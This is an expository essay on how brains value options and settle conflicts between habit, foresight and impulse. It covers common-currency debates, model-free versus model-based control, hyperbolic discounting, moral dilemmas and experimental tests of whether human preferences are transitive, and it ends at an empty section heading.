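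In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada (2026) answers these arguments by pointing out that the animal with four actions has to learn which tendencies to strengthen. If an action brings food worth 3 and pain worth −1, the animal has to combine them into a total of 2 to tell whether to repeat the action. So it needs a common scale when it learns, even if it doesn't use one when it chooses. Some recordings from monkeys fit this idea. Dopamine neurons, which signal whether a reward is better or worse than expected, respond similarly to juice and to information about upcoming juice.

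Hayden and Niv largely concede this point, since they say that models of learning from reward assume that different rewards can be added together. The remaining disagreement is about what happens at the moment of choice, which matters most for coherence. Comparing options afresh on one scale keeps people's choices consistent, but if people use the scale only to train habits, habits learned in different settings may contradict one another, as in Palminteri's experiment. The common currency that Sripada defends may therefore do little to make people consistent.

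Sripada also has a more general argument. People make trade-offs among goods such as food, money, safety and leisure, and it is hard to see how a brain could store every possible trade-off separately, or update them all when one good changed. If the parent's office moved next door to her home, her choices about lunch, childcare and exercise would all change. With a single scale, she could work out each option's new value and compare the results. This is a good reason to expect brains to use one scale often, but it does not show that they always do, and Sripada allows for exceptions.

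A middle position is that people have several scales, each for a limited purpose. Walasek and Brown deny that there is a universal scale but accept that people can make trade-offs within a single kind of value. If being outgoing and conscientious both improve teaching, selectors can judge that a much more outgoing candidate may be the better teacher despite being slightly less conscientious. They get stuck only when they have to weigh teaching against research. If so, brain scans of people choosing between snacks and trinkets could reveal a real scale that does not extend to the choice between having a child and pursuing a career.

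### Several signals at once

A single scale may be hard to identify because too many brain signals are candidates for it. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, note that researchers have found signals related to value throughout the brain, even in visual areas. In monkeys and rats, some of these signals appear in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, before they appear in the frontal areas.

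Stott and Redish consider three explanations. The first is that the areas all do the same calculation, which they think is unlikely because the signals differ in subtle ways. The second is that worth adjusts the strength of other signals, as when an animal looks harder at something it wants. Shuster and Levy's results support this for some areas, since they found that visual areas responded to the worth of what people saw and auditory areas to the worth of what they heard. The third is that the brain contains several decision-making systems, each of which evaluates options in its own way.

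Only the last of these seriously threatens coherence. Stott and Redish argue that if there are several such systems, either something keeps their rankings of the options the same, or the brain must have a way to act when they disagree. They ask whether such disagreement could explain familiar inconsistencies, such as people's tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently, but they leave this open. Sripada answers that the brain can also use a common currency one level up, to settle which system or strategy to use. The parent might weigh the likely benefit of thinking about her morning against the effort, and decide to follow her usual routine.

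*Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex* (Soltani and Koechlin, 2021) describes two kinds of learning that could come to disagree. One links a situation directly to the action that brought a reward there, without recording what the reward was. The other predicts what each action will lead to. An animal that was hungry yesterday and is thirsty today may still feel drawn to the tree where it found fruit, while also predicting that it would find water at the stream. Soltani and Koechlin think that the two kinds of learning mostly support each other. The first is quick and the second adapts better when needs change, so an animal with both will do better than an animal with only one.

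Soltani and Koechlin also review evidence that people and monkeys often add the chance of a reward to its size, although multiplying them would give the correct average. Suppose one option offers an 80% chance of 2 drops of juice and another offers a 30% chance of 6 drops. Multiplying gives averages of 1.6 and 1.8 drops, so the second option is better. An animal that instead scores each option by adding 10 times the chance to the number of drops gives the first 8 + 2 = 10 and the second 3 + 6 = 9, so it chooses the first.

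This rule is mistaken, but it is coherent because it gives every option one score. However, the weight that animals and people put on the chance of a reward also depends on how quickly their surroundings are changing. If the weight fell from 10 to 5, the scores would become 4 + 2 = 6 and 1.5 + 6 = 7.5, and the animal would now choose the second option. Someone who recorded its choices in both conditions would see its preference reverse, even though it used only one scale at each moment.

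### When the other options change the signal

Even a brain with a single, unchanging ranking could produce inconsistent choices because of how neurons encode value. A neuron has a maximum firing rate, so it cannot have a separate rate for the value of everything from a raisin to a house. Louie and Glimcher (2012), in *Efficient coding and the neural representation of value*, review the forms these value signals take in different parts of the brain. In one form, called divisive normalization, the signal for each option is its value divided by the sum of a constant and the total value of all the options on offer.

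Suppose the parent is choosing how to spend Saturday with her child. The park is worth 10 to her and the library 8. Then she remembers the swimming pool, which is worth 6. With a constant of 1, the signals are as follows.

| Options | Park | Library | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and library | 10/19 = 0.526 | 8/19 = 0.421 | 0.105 |
| Park, library and pool | 10/25 = 0.40 | 8/25 = 0.32 | 0.08 |

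The park still has the strongest signal, so if the signals were exact she would choose it with or without the pool. But neurons are noisy. If each signal varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.05, the library will seem better than the park about 7% of the time when they are the only two options, and about 13% of the time once she has thought of the pool. Thinking of the pool nearly doubles her chance of ranking the other two in the wrong order, even though she likes them as much as before.

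Over a year of Saturdays, some of her choices would contradict others, so they would fail a strict test of coherence. Reflecting on her values would not help, because they don't cause the contradictions, but narrowing the list to two before deciding might. Researchers disagree about whether a third option affects people this way, and Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2020) defended the idea in *Divisive normalization does influence decisions with multiple alternatives*.

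Brains may also correct for some of these distortions. In monkeys, the neurons that track the value of each juice adjust to the range of offers, so the best offer in a narrow range and the best in a wide range produce a similar response. Suppose that juice A is never worth more than 5 and juice B never more than 10, and that each neuron fires 100 times a second for the best offer of its juice. An offer of A worth 4 would then produce 80 spikes a second and an offer of B worth 6 only 60, so a monkey that compared the firing rates would choose the worse offer. But according to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, changing the range of offers did not change the monkeys' preferences, so some later step in the decision must take the range into account.

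The correction is sometimes imperfect. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* compares monkeys' choices between two offers shown together with their choices between offers shown one after the other. When the offers came one after the other, the monkeys chose less accurately, leaned towards the second offer, and favoured the juice they generally preferred more than its amount justified. People usually meet their options one at a time, so if they have the same biases, they may be less consistent in daily life than in experiments that show them every option at once.

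### Choosing between opposed values

Values such as honesty and ambition are very different from preferences for snacks and trinkets. Psychologists often study them using Schwartz's model, which arranges ten broad types of value in a circle according to the motives behind them. Neighbouring types, such as power and achievement, support each other, while opposite types conflict. For instance, pursuing novelty is likely to upset old customs. The parent's care for her child falls under benevolence and her ambition under achievement, and the model treats these two types as opposed.

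In *Neural evidence of motivational conflict between social values* (2017), Leszkowicz, Linden and colleagues showed 23 people pairs of values and asked which mattered more as a guiding principle in their lives. Participants took longer to choose between compatible values, such as wealth and success (2,149 milliseconds on average), than between opposed ones, such as curiosity and stability (1,964 milliseconds). Brain scans of 22 of them also showed more activity during choices between compatible values in several frontal regions that other studies had linked to conflict.

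Leszkowicz and colleagues had predicted this. People who care a great deal about stability tend to care less about curiosity, so they can choose between the two quickly. Somebody who wants wealth will often want success about as much, so that choice takes longer. The parent is unusual because she cares strongly about two opposed values, and Leszkowicz and colleagues note that people like her may feel more conflict between opposed values than between compatible ones.

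The result is compatible with a common scale. If someone rates stability at 9, curiosity at 3, and wealth and success both at 6, choosing between wealth and success on one scale would also take longer than choosing between stability and curiosity, because the ratings are closer. Leszkowicz and colleagues doubt that closeness alone explains the delay, because they saw no extra activity in a brain area that people normally use to compare sizes. But they accept that their task could not separate conflict from difficulty. The task also only asked people which value mattered more, without making them give anything up.

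### What would settle the dispute

In an experiment by Rich and Wallis (2016), monkeys saw pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice, and a computer program could identify the amount on offer from the activity of their neurons. The neurons might have been tracking the juice's value or only telling four labels apart. To find out which, Hayden and Niv suggest showing a monkey two of the 0.05 pictures together, a combination it has never seen. If its neurons respond as they do to the 0.10 picture, they are doing more than recognizing labels. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this when they wrote.

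A neuron that tracked only the volume of juice would also pass that test, so a stricter version would mix two juices. At the exchange rate from Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's first study, one drop of A plus two of B should be worth 6.1 drops of B. If the monkey's choices confirmed this and its neurons responded the same way to the mixture and to 6.1 drops of B, labels and volume could not explain the match.

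Hayden and Niv also want evidence that the signal follows worth and not just preference. People can come to prefer something merely because an experimenter drew their attention to it, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes when this happens. Hayden and Niv count this against a pure signal of worth, but a defender could reply that the thing is now worth more to the person. They admit that nobody has a measure of worth independent of what people choose, so it is hard to see how any recording could settle that part of the dispute.

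The more useful test of coherence is whether a person trades one good for another at the same rate in different settings. Researchers could measure how much free time the parent would give up to finish a report, first in the office on Friday and then at home on Saturday. If the rate stayed the same, her choices would be coherent in this respect, however many scales her brain used. If it changed although she was no more tired and had learned nothing new, her choices would be inconsistent, even if researchers found a common scale in her frontal lobes.

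## How the brain settles contests between conflicting desires

People who want two incompatible things still have to do one of them. When the parent's alarm goes off at six, she wants both to sleep and to finish her slides, and a minute later she has either got up or gone back to sleep. Her brain has settled on one action, whether or not it values the two options on a single scale.

### Three controllers

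Neuroscientists distinguish three controllers, processes that can each produce an action. The Pavlovian controller makes an animal approach whatever predicts something good and hold back from whatever predicts something bad. Animals learn the predictions, but the responses are built in. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* gives the familiar example of an animal that hears a bell before its meals until the bell alone makes it salivate. Dolan and Dayan (2013) point out in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that these responses occur whether or not they help. For example, the parent may freeze when a dog barks at her from behind a locked gate.

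The model-free controller repeats actions that have turned out well. It stores a number for each action in each situation and updates the number by a simple rule:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the stored value, r is the reward the action just brought, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the parent starts buying crisps from a machine at work. Each packet brings a reward of 8, and her learning rate is 0.5. Her stored value rises from 0 to 4 after the first packet, then to 6, then to 7, and keeps approaching 8. The number contains no record of what crisps taste like or why she enjoyed them.

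The model-based controller works out what each action is likely to lead to and how good that would be now. Dolan and Dayan illustrate the difference with a maze that has a short, a medium and a long path. An animal that usually takes the short path finds it blocked by a boulder. In one version the boulder blocks only the short path, and in another it also blocks the medium path. An animal with a mental map can go back to the start and work out whether the medium path is still open. An animal with only stored values tries the medium path in both versions, because that path has been its next best in the past. Planning quickly becomes difficult, though, because a planner who faces two choices at each of ten steps has 1,024 routes to consider.

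To find out which of the two learned controllers is guiding an animal, researchers train it to press a lever for food and then make the food less appealing. *From Actions to Habits* describes two ways to do this, either letting the animal eat its fill or making it sick with an injection after it eats. The researchers then let it press the lever again but deliver no food, so that it can't learn from the results. An animal that is planning will press less, while one acting from habit will keep pressing. Dolan and Dayan report a similar experiment with people, in which those who had trained briefly lost interest in the devalued reward and those who had trained for much longer kept working for it.

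### A snack she no longer wants

Suppose the parent's stored value for crisps has reached 8 when she catches a stomach illness. She recovers, but she knows that for the next few weeks eating crisps will make her feel sick, so their foreseen value is now −2. The stored value is still 8, because she hasn't eaten any crisps since.

Researchers often assume that people add the two values together, with a weight on each. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives the standard formula, in which w is the weight on foresight:

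total = w × foreseen value + (1 − w) × stored value

If w is 0.4, the total for crisps is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 8 = 4.0. If walking past the machine is worth 0, she still takes the crisps, though she may be annoyed with herself. *Cognitive Control of Eating* explains in the same way why people take cookies while trying to avoid high-calorie snacks.

She will soon learn from experience. If the first packet brings a reward of −2, her stored value falls from 8 to 3 and the total to 1.0, so she buys another. After the second packet, the stored value is 0.5 and the total is −0.5, so she stops buying. Had the illness been worse, with a foreseen value of −15, the total would have been −1.2 before she ate anything, and she would not have bought even the first packet. Experiments show a similar pattern. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*,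 reviewed studies in which a cue prompts people to act for a reward they have learned about. Making the reward slightly less attractive did not weaken this tendency, but making it very unattractive did.

If the parent's values and the weight of 0.4 stayed fixed, all her choices would fit a single ranking, although she would disown parts of it. If the weight changed, she would contradict herself. At a weight of 0.9, for example, crisps would score −1.0 and she would refuse them, even though their stored value and the nausea she expected would be the same. How consistent people are therefore depends on what determines the weight.

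### When habit and foresight disagree

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task to measure the weight. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials, which began with a choice between two symbols. Each symbol usually led to its own second screen, but 30% of the time it led to the other symbol's screen. There they chose again and sometimes won money.

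Model-free learning and planning favor different choices after an unusual trial. Say a player picks the first symbol, lands on the screen that usually follows the second, and wins. Under the model-free rule, she would pick the first symbol again, because money followed it. A planner would switch to the second symbol, because it is more likely to lead to the screen where she won. Daw and colleagues found both tendencies, and the median participant gave planning a weight of 39%, almost the same as the parent's. This weight differs in other groups. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), it averaged 63% among people with alcohol use disorder and was no lower in those with a severe disorder.

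Most researchers have assumed that the weight stays the same however much the two controllers disagree. Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, tested this by reanalysing four datasets covering 553 people. They separated two kinds of disagreement. Action conflict occurs when the controllers favour different options, and value conflict is the size of the gap between their preferences. Suppose foresight rates crisps at −2 and an apple at 3, while the parent's stored values are 8 for crisps and 3 for an apple. Foresight favours the apple by 5 and habit favours the crisps by 5, so there is action conflict, and the value conflict is 10. If both controllers favoured the crisps, one by 1 and the other by 5, the value conflict would be 4 and there would be no action conflict.

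Lei and Solway expected that when the controllers favoured different options, greater value conflict would increase the influence of planning or reduce that of habit. They found almost the reverse. The table shows what happened as value conflict increased. Caution means how much evidence people seemed to need before they chose, estimated from their choices and reaction times together.

| Dataset | People | Planning, same favourite | Planning, different favourites | Caution |
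|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task, in the laboratory | 115 | Weaker | Weaker | Higher |
| Original task, online | 175 | Weaker | Weaker | Higher |
| Original task, previously unpublished | 84 | Weaker | Weaker | No clear change |
| Newer task, online | 179 | Weaker | No clear change | Higher |

The influence of habit did not change significantly with the degree of value conflict in any dataset. In three datasets, habit lost some influence whenever it favoured a different option from planning, regardless of how large the conflict was, but planning may have lost as much.

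If the parent's brain works like this, it gives foresight the least weight when she most needs it. Lowering that weight from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the total for crisps from 4.0 to 5.0. But the result has a serious weakness, because value conflict in the original task had a correlation above 0.9 with the strength of the habitual preference alone. People may plan less whenever that preference is strong, whether or not foresight favours the same option. There is also some doubt about what the task measures. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that model-free strategies can look like planning in some versions of it.

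### Competing bids for action

Weighted totals describe what people choose but don't explain how the brain gets from several impulses to one movement. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes a model by the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and colleagues in which this happens in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Many brain systems send the basal ganglia something like bids for particular actions. Through connections that loop back, a strong bid suppresses the systems behind competing bids until one action is dominant enough to go ahead.

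A toy example shows how the suppression widens the gap between rival bids. Suppose each bid falls by half its rival's strength. The parent is eating lunch while her child plays upstairs, and her bids are 6 for eating and 4 for checking on the child. After suppression, eating has 6 − 2 = 4 and checking has 4 − 3 = 1, so a lead of 2 has grown to 3 and she keeps eating. Then the child screams, and the bid for checking jumps to 10. Checking now has 10 − 3 = 7 and eating has 6 − 5 = 1, so she goes upstairs without hesitating.

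This mechanism makes people decisive but not necessarily consistent. How strongly a desire competes depends partly on what has just caught a person's attention, so she may answer a buzzing phone instead of following a plan that matters far more to her. She would have followed the plan if the phone had been in another room.

### Wanting without liking

How strongly an animal wants a reward can also differ from how much it enjoys it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull that a reward or a sign of it exerts, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. He judges liking in rats from their faces, because they lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. When Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that respond to reward, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved, but they still licked their lips as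 usual when sugar touched their tongues. Mice with unusually high levels of dopamine went after sweet food more eagerly than normal mice but didn't seem to enjoy it more.

Dolan and Dayan describe another experiment from Berridge's laboratory, in which rats learned to avoid a signal that came before an unpleasantly salty taste. The experimenters then deprived the rats of salt. The first time the rats met the signal again, they were drawn to it, before they could discover that salt now tasted good. Under the model-free rule, a stored value changes only with new experience, so some other process must have changed what the rats wanted.

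According to *The Addict in Us all*, craving and habit in people can each act without the other, though they often go together. A smoker may light up at the bus stop without craving a cigarette, or crave one on a plane where none of her usual cues are present. An economist who watched only her purchases could not tell whether she bought cigarettes out of craving, habit or enjoyment. If she bought them consistently, her choices would pass GARP even if she neither enjoyed nor endorsed what she wanted.

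The way a choice is set up can also change which desire wins. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* (Regier and Redish, 2015) describes rats that would press a lever more times for a drug than for saccharin, a sweetener, but took the saccharin when offered a choice between the two. Which reward the rats valued more therefore depended on how their preference was measured. Regier and Redish think that a choice between two concrete options prompts deliberation, while a single option leaves more to automatic processes.

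They use this idea to explain a puzzle about an addiction treatment in which patients earn a small reward for each drug-free urine sample. One programme for cocaine users paid $2.50 for the first clean sample. If patients decided only by adding up gains and losses, losing $2.50 would affect them like a small rise in the price of cocaine. Regier and Redish estimate that patients were spending about $99 a day, so losing the reward was like paying about 13 cents more for a $5 unit. Survey answers from cocaine users suggest that such a rise would reduce consumption by 1.6%. In 21 of the 27 studies that Regier and Redish examined, the treatment worked better than this kind of calculation predicted. The comparison is rough, because patients who enter treatment already want to stop and often get other help. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the offer changes how patients decide, as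 well as what abstinence is worth to them.

### When the nearer reward wins

Which of two desires is stronger may change as time passes. In one common formula for what psychologists call hyperbolic discounting, the present value of a reward is V = A/(1 + D), where A is the amount and D is the delay in days. Suppose someone can have £30 on day 10 or £100 on day 13. On day 0, the £100 has the higher present value, about £7.14 against £2.73. On day 10, the £30 does, at £30 against £25.

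| Seen from | £30 on day 10 | £100 on day 13 | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 30/11 = 2.7 | 100/14 = 7.1 | £100 |
| Day 9 | 30/2 = 15 | 100/5 = 20 | £100 |
| Day 10 | 30/1 = 30 | 100/4 = 25 | £30 |

She prefers the £100 for more than nine days, then switches to the £30 about seven hours before it arrives. Her opinion of money hasn't changed, and she has learned nothing new. She switches because the formula makes a reward's value rise very steeply just before it arrives. If each day of delay took off a fixed percentage instead, she would never switch. At 20% a day, the three extra days would always reduce the £100 to the equivalent of £51, which is more than £30 however far off the rewards are.

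Her ranking is coherent at each moment, so the switch counts as incoherence only if coherence requires stability over time. Either way, the switch can cost her money, because she would pay a small fee on day 0 to exchange the £30 for the £100 and another on day 10 to change back.

In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues suggested that such reversals come from a contest between two systems. They scanned people choosing between smaller, sooner gift vouchers and larger, later ones. Several areas with strong dopamine connections, including the ventral striatum, were more active when people could have one of the vouchers that day. Other areas, towards the side of the frontal lobes and in the parietal lobes, were active whatever the delay, and relatively more active when people chose to wait. McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system responds mainly to immediate rewards, while a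 more patient one evaluates rewards at any delay.

Suppose, as a simple version of this idea, that every delayed reward counts for a quarter of its amount. On day 0 the parent compares £7.50 with £25 and prefers the £100. On day 10, when the £30 is immediate, she compares £30 with £25 and prefers the £30. Her choices are the same as under the hyperbolic formula, so we can't tell from them whether she has one system or two.

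In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher offered people $20 immediately or a larger sum later, and used each person's choices to work out how steeply that person discounted the future. Activity in the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, areas that McClure and colleagues had assigned to the impatient system, tracked the value that each person placed on the delayed sum, even when it was months away. A system that responded only to immediate rewards would not track the value of delayed ones. Kable and Glimcher concluded that these areas represent the value of rewards at every delay.

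Kable and Glimcher's reading also explains McClure's result. Under the hyperbolic formula, an immediate £30 is worth 30 and the same sum in ten days is worth 2.7, so a brain area that tracked value on one scale would respond more strongly to the immediate offer. Kable and Glimcher have the stronger case because they measured each person's own discounting. A person can evidently reverse her preferences without switching between an impatient self and a patient one, though they did not show that only one process contributes to the total value.

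### Why pushing feels worse than pulling a lever

*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) applies the three controllers to moral dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a large man is standing on a footbridge over the track, where his body could stop it. People are much less willing to say it is permissible to push him off than to drop him through a trapdoor by flipping a switch, although he dies and the five live in both cases.

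According to Crockett, the brain in effect combines the controllers' outputs like votes. The model-based controller favours saving the five, whether that means pushing someone or flipping a switch. But children who push or hit others see them cry and get into trouble, so the model-free controller attaches a low value to pushing people. It has less reason to do so for flipping switches, since few children have been punished for that. Imagining pushing someone by hand also leads people to expect screams and blood, which triggers the Pavlovian tendency to hold back. Pushing therefore gets more votes against it than flipping a switch.

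Crockett also explains why people object more to using the man as a means than to killing him as a side effect, as in the version where the switch diverts the trolley onto a side track where he is standing. She suggests that people thinking through an action's consequences tend to cut a line of thought short once it reaches something horrible. Suppose each life counts for 1, and everything from the horrible event onwards loses half its weight. On the side track, the death and the rescue lie on separate branches, so only the death loses weight and flipping the switch scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. With the trapdoor, the rescue comes about through the death, so both lose half their weight and the score is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0.

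Fiery Cushman also argued in 2013 that people attach value to actions as well as to outcomes, and that the value they attach to actions is model-free. He and colleagues had earlier asked people to carry out pretend harms, such as hitting an experimenter's false leg with a hammer. People's blood vessels tightened more, a sign of stress, than when they watched someone else do it. They knew nobody would be hurt, so foresight alone can't explain the reaction. Cushman works mainly with two systems, like Joshua Greene, who contrasts automatic emotion with controlled reasoning. Crockett's third controller helps explain the difference between means and side effects, but most of her evidence is indirect. For example, stress shifts people towards stored values and also makes them less willing to sacrifice one person to save five.

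The origin of the reluctance to push doesn't show that it is a mistake like the parent's with the crisps, where a stored value no longer fits the facts. The parent thinks she would be better off without the crisps, whereas many people still think on reflection that it is wrong to use a man's body as a brake. Crockett adds that rules against harmful acts help to keep people out of trouble when they can't foresee the outcome, as is usually the case outside philosophical thought experiments.

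### Two systems, or one objective?

In some of these contests, a quick, learned response gets in the way of a deliberate one, which partly fits the labels System 1 and System 2. The psychologist Narziss Ach had people practise answering nonsense syllables with rhymes, such as "tup" for "zup". When he then asked them to rearrange the letters instead, they were slower and made more mistakes with the syllables they had practised than with new ones, because the learned rhymes interfered. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* describes these experiments but argues against dividing the control of action into two parts.

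The division between fast, impulsive control and slow thought is wrong in several ways. Fast control includes at least two controllers that can oppose each other. A nervous but well-practised driver, for example, may have both an urge to freeze and a habit of braking. Fast control also isn't always impulsive. Regier and Redish mention the experienced fire chief who makes the right decision without deliberating. Slow thought can also serve a craving, as when a smoker carefully plans how to get to a shop before it closes.

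The two sides are also hard to separate in the brain. Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum reflected both stored values and foresight, in proportions that matched each person's choices. They had expected it to reflect stored values alone, and they suggest that planning may help to train habits. Dolan and Dayan report that the sudden change in what salt-deprived animals want, which looks like a kind of foresight, occurs even in animals without a cortex. The terms System 1 and System 2 therefore don't describe the two sides of an inner conflict well, though they are adequate for fast and slow thinking.

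It is less clear what decides how much weight each controller gets. *Hierarchical Action Control* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has an arbitrator. Sripada's best evidence that the brain weighs the controllers' benefits and drawbacks on one scale comes from experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman. People in these experiments planned more when the rewards were larger, but only if planning made their choices more accurate. A crude rule such as "think harder when more is at stake" would have made them plan more for larger rewards even when planning didn't improve accuracy.

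Other findings fit this account. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* found that people planned more as their task became more complex, but fell back on stored values when it was also highly uncertain, which would have made planning laborious and unreliable. *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* (2026) found that people relied less on planning as they practised a maze, even when they could see the whole maze from the start. They already knew the layout, so they probably planned less because planning takes effort.

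Lei and Solway could not explain their result as a trade-off between benefits and drawbacks, because planning lost influence even when both controllers favoured the same option and more planning would have sped up the decision. Some people also seem to balance the controllers poorly. In *Disorders of compulsivity* (2024), people with alcohol use disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder relied less than others on planning in a task where planning was the best strategy.

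A stricter test would compare different goods. In *Model-based prioritization for acquiring protection*, people made two-stage choices to gain either coins or protection from a threat, and some trials were worth five times as much as others. They planned more for protection. This could mean that the brain has a special rule for danger, or just that a unit of protection mattered more to them than a coin. To find out, researchers could first measure how many coins people would give up for one unit of protection. If they would give up three, and planning takes the same effort in both tasks, people with a single objective should plan as hard for three coins as for one unit of protection. Researchers would have to measure that effort separately, because otherwise they could explain any difference by assuming that planning was easier in one task.

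## How consistent people's choices and moral judgements are when tested

Researchers can check whether a person's choices fit a single ranking without knowing how many controllers the brain has. Psychologists who looked for contradictions found several kinds. People were more consistent when economists asked them to divide money, and also in the most detailed experiment on moral judgement.

### Circular choices among gambles

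In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment designed to elicit circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. He used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. These are the gambles in 2007 dollars.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
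| c | 9/24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, so they would choose a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e. But he expected them to choose e over a, because the difference in chance between those two would be too large to ignore. From 18 volunteers he picked the eight who seemed most likely to behave this way and offered them each of the ten possible pairs 20 times. He counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time. By that standard, some of the eight had circular preferences.

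Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reject this standard in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week, each time choosing between two places the student suggests. Over many weeks she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. But she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place.

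| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Her ranking is transitive every day, and the circle appears only when the student adds up her choices across days.

A better test checks whether a person's choices could come from a ranking that may change but is always transitive. If they do, the share of times she picks A over B, plus the share of times she picks B over C, minus the share of times she picks A over C, can't be more than 1. The professor scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time passes Tversky's test but scores 1.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce her choices.

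Six of Tversky's eight participants broke this limit, but only one broke it by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not selected for inconsistency. Each student made 818 choices, mostly among three sets of gambles, two for money and one for prizes such as coffees and paperbacks. One student clearly broke the limit, in both sets of money gambles. This was two of 54 sets of choices, about as many as chance alone might produce. The test was fairly sensitive, detecting about 77% of simulated patterns that broke the limit.

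Some researchers still think Tversky was right about many people. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, fitted a model to six replications of his experiment. Depending on its settings, the model can produce either transitive or circular choices. It fitted most individuals well, and many of them failed Tversky's test in the way it predicted, although the professor would fail that test too.

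A more serious problem is that the same percentages can have different causes. Suppose a second professor has circular preferences but picks the wrong place a third of the time by mistake. Her choices will split two-thirds to one-third on each pair, just like the first professor's. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts Regenwetter's method with one that assumes a person's preferences stay fixed within each block of questions, though the person may make mistakes. If the student asked about all three pairs at a single meeting, the first professor would never give circular answers, while the second would about a third of the time.

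Regenwetter's result also supports only the claim that people are consistent at any given moment. Unlike the professor, who has a good reason to change her ranking between Monday and Wednesday, a student who ranks the same gambles differently twice in an hour has probably learned nothing in between. If the student's ranking went through the same three stages as the professor's, someone could charge her for three switches and leave her where she began, just as the recruiter did with the parent. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes a similar pattern in choices among artworks, brands and gambles, even in people with damage to the frontal lobes.

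People who think more carefully may be more consistent, but only in some choices. In *Measurements of Rationality*, people who scored higher on tests of reflective thinking had more transitive preferences when the options were abstract, but not when they were concrete.

### When prices and choices disagree

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a contradiction in people's choices between pairs of bets. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of £10 and another offers a 15% chance of £60, so both pay £9 on average. Many people choose the first bet but ask for more money to sell the second. Random changes in how people rank the bets can't explain this, because the contradiction mostly runs in one direction.

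Suppose someone chooses the likely bet over the long shot, but would sell the likely bet for £8 and the long shot for £11. Her preferences are then circular, because she prefers the long shot to £10, £10 to the likely bet, and the likely bet to the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless methods had produced the effect, but they still found it in their stricter experiments in 1979.

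Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later found that most of the reversals occur because people ask too much for the long shot. They seem to do this because they pay more attention to the size of the prize when they have to name a sum of money. Like the rats offered a drug and saccharin, they rank the options differently depending on how researchers measure their preferences. Someone who notices her own reversal may have no trouble lowering her price for the long shot, since she probably doesn't care much about the number she gave.

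### Trade-offs that people refuse to make

Other contradictions involve values people care about deeply. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a young boy or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. People were angry with him for even considering keeping the money. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then paid for the transplant. When he had to choose between two boys who each needed a liver, they thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock called the first choice a taboo trade-off and the second a tragic trade-off. The first is taboo because it sets something people hold sacred against money.

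Refusing such a trade can be coherent, because someone could consistently put a child's life above any sum of money, but hardly anyone does. A voter might insist that the hospital must spend £1 million to save one child, yet oppose spending £200,000 on a railway barrier expected to save one child. Her first judgement implies that a child's life is worth at least £1 million, and her second implies that it is worth less than £200,000. She might answer that a child we can identify has a stronger claim than one nobody can identify yet. Whether she is inconsistent then depends on whether that difference matters morally.

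People will sometimes allow a rule that sounds absolute to be broken for enough money. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes experiments in which a stranger offers someone a large sum, such as $1 million, to paint a neighbour's house blue without asking. Many participants thought it acceptable to take the money if it was enough to compensate the neighbour. They were less willing to allow it if the neighbour was unreasonable and unlikely to agree. They seem to have treated the property rule as a way to protect the neighbour's interests, which a large enough payment could also serve.

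### Dividing money

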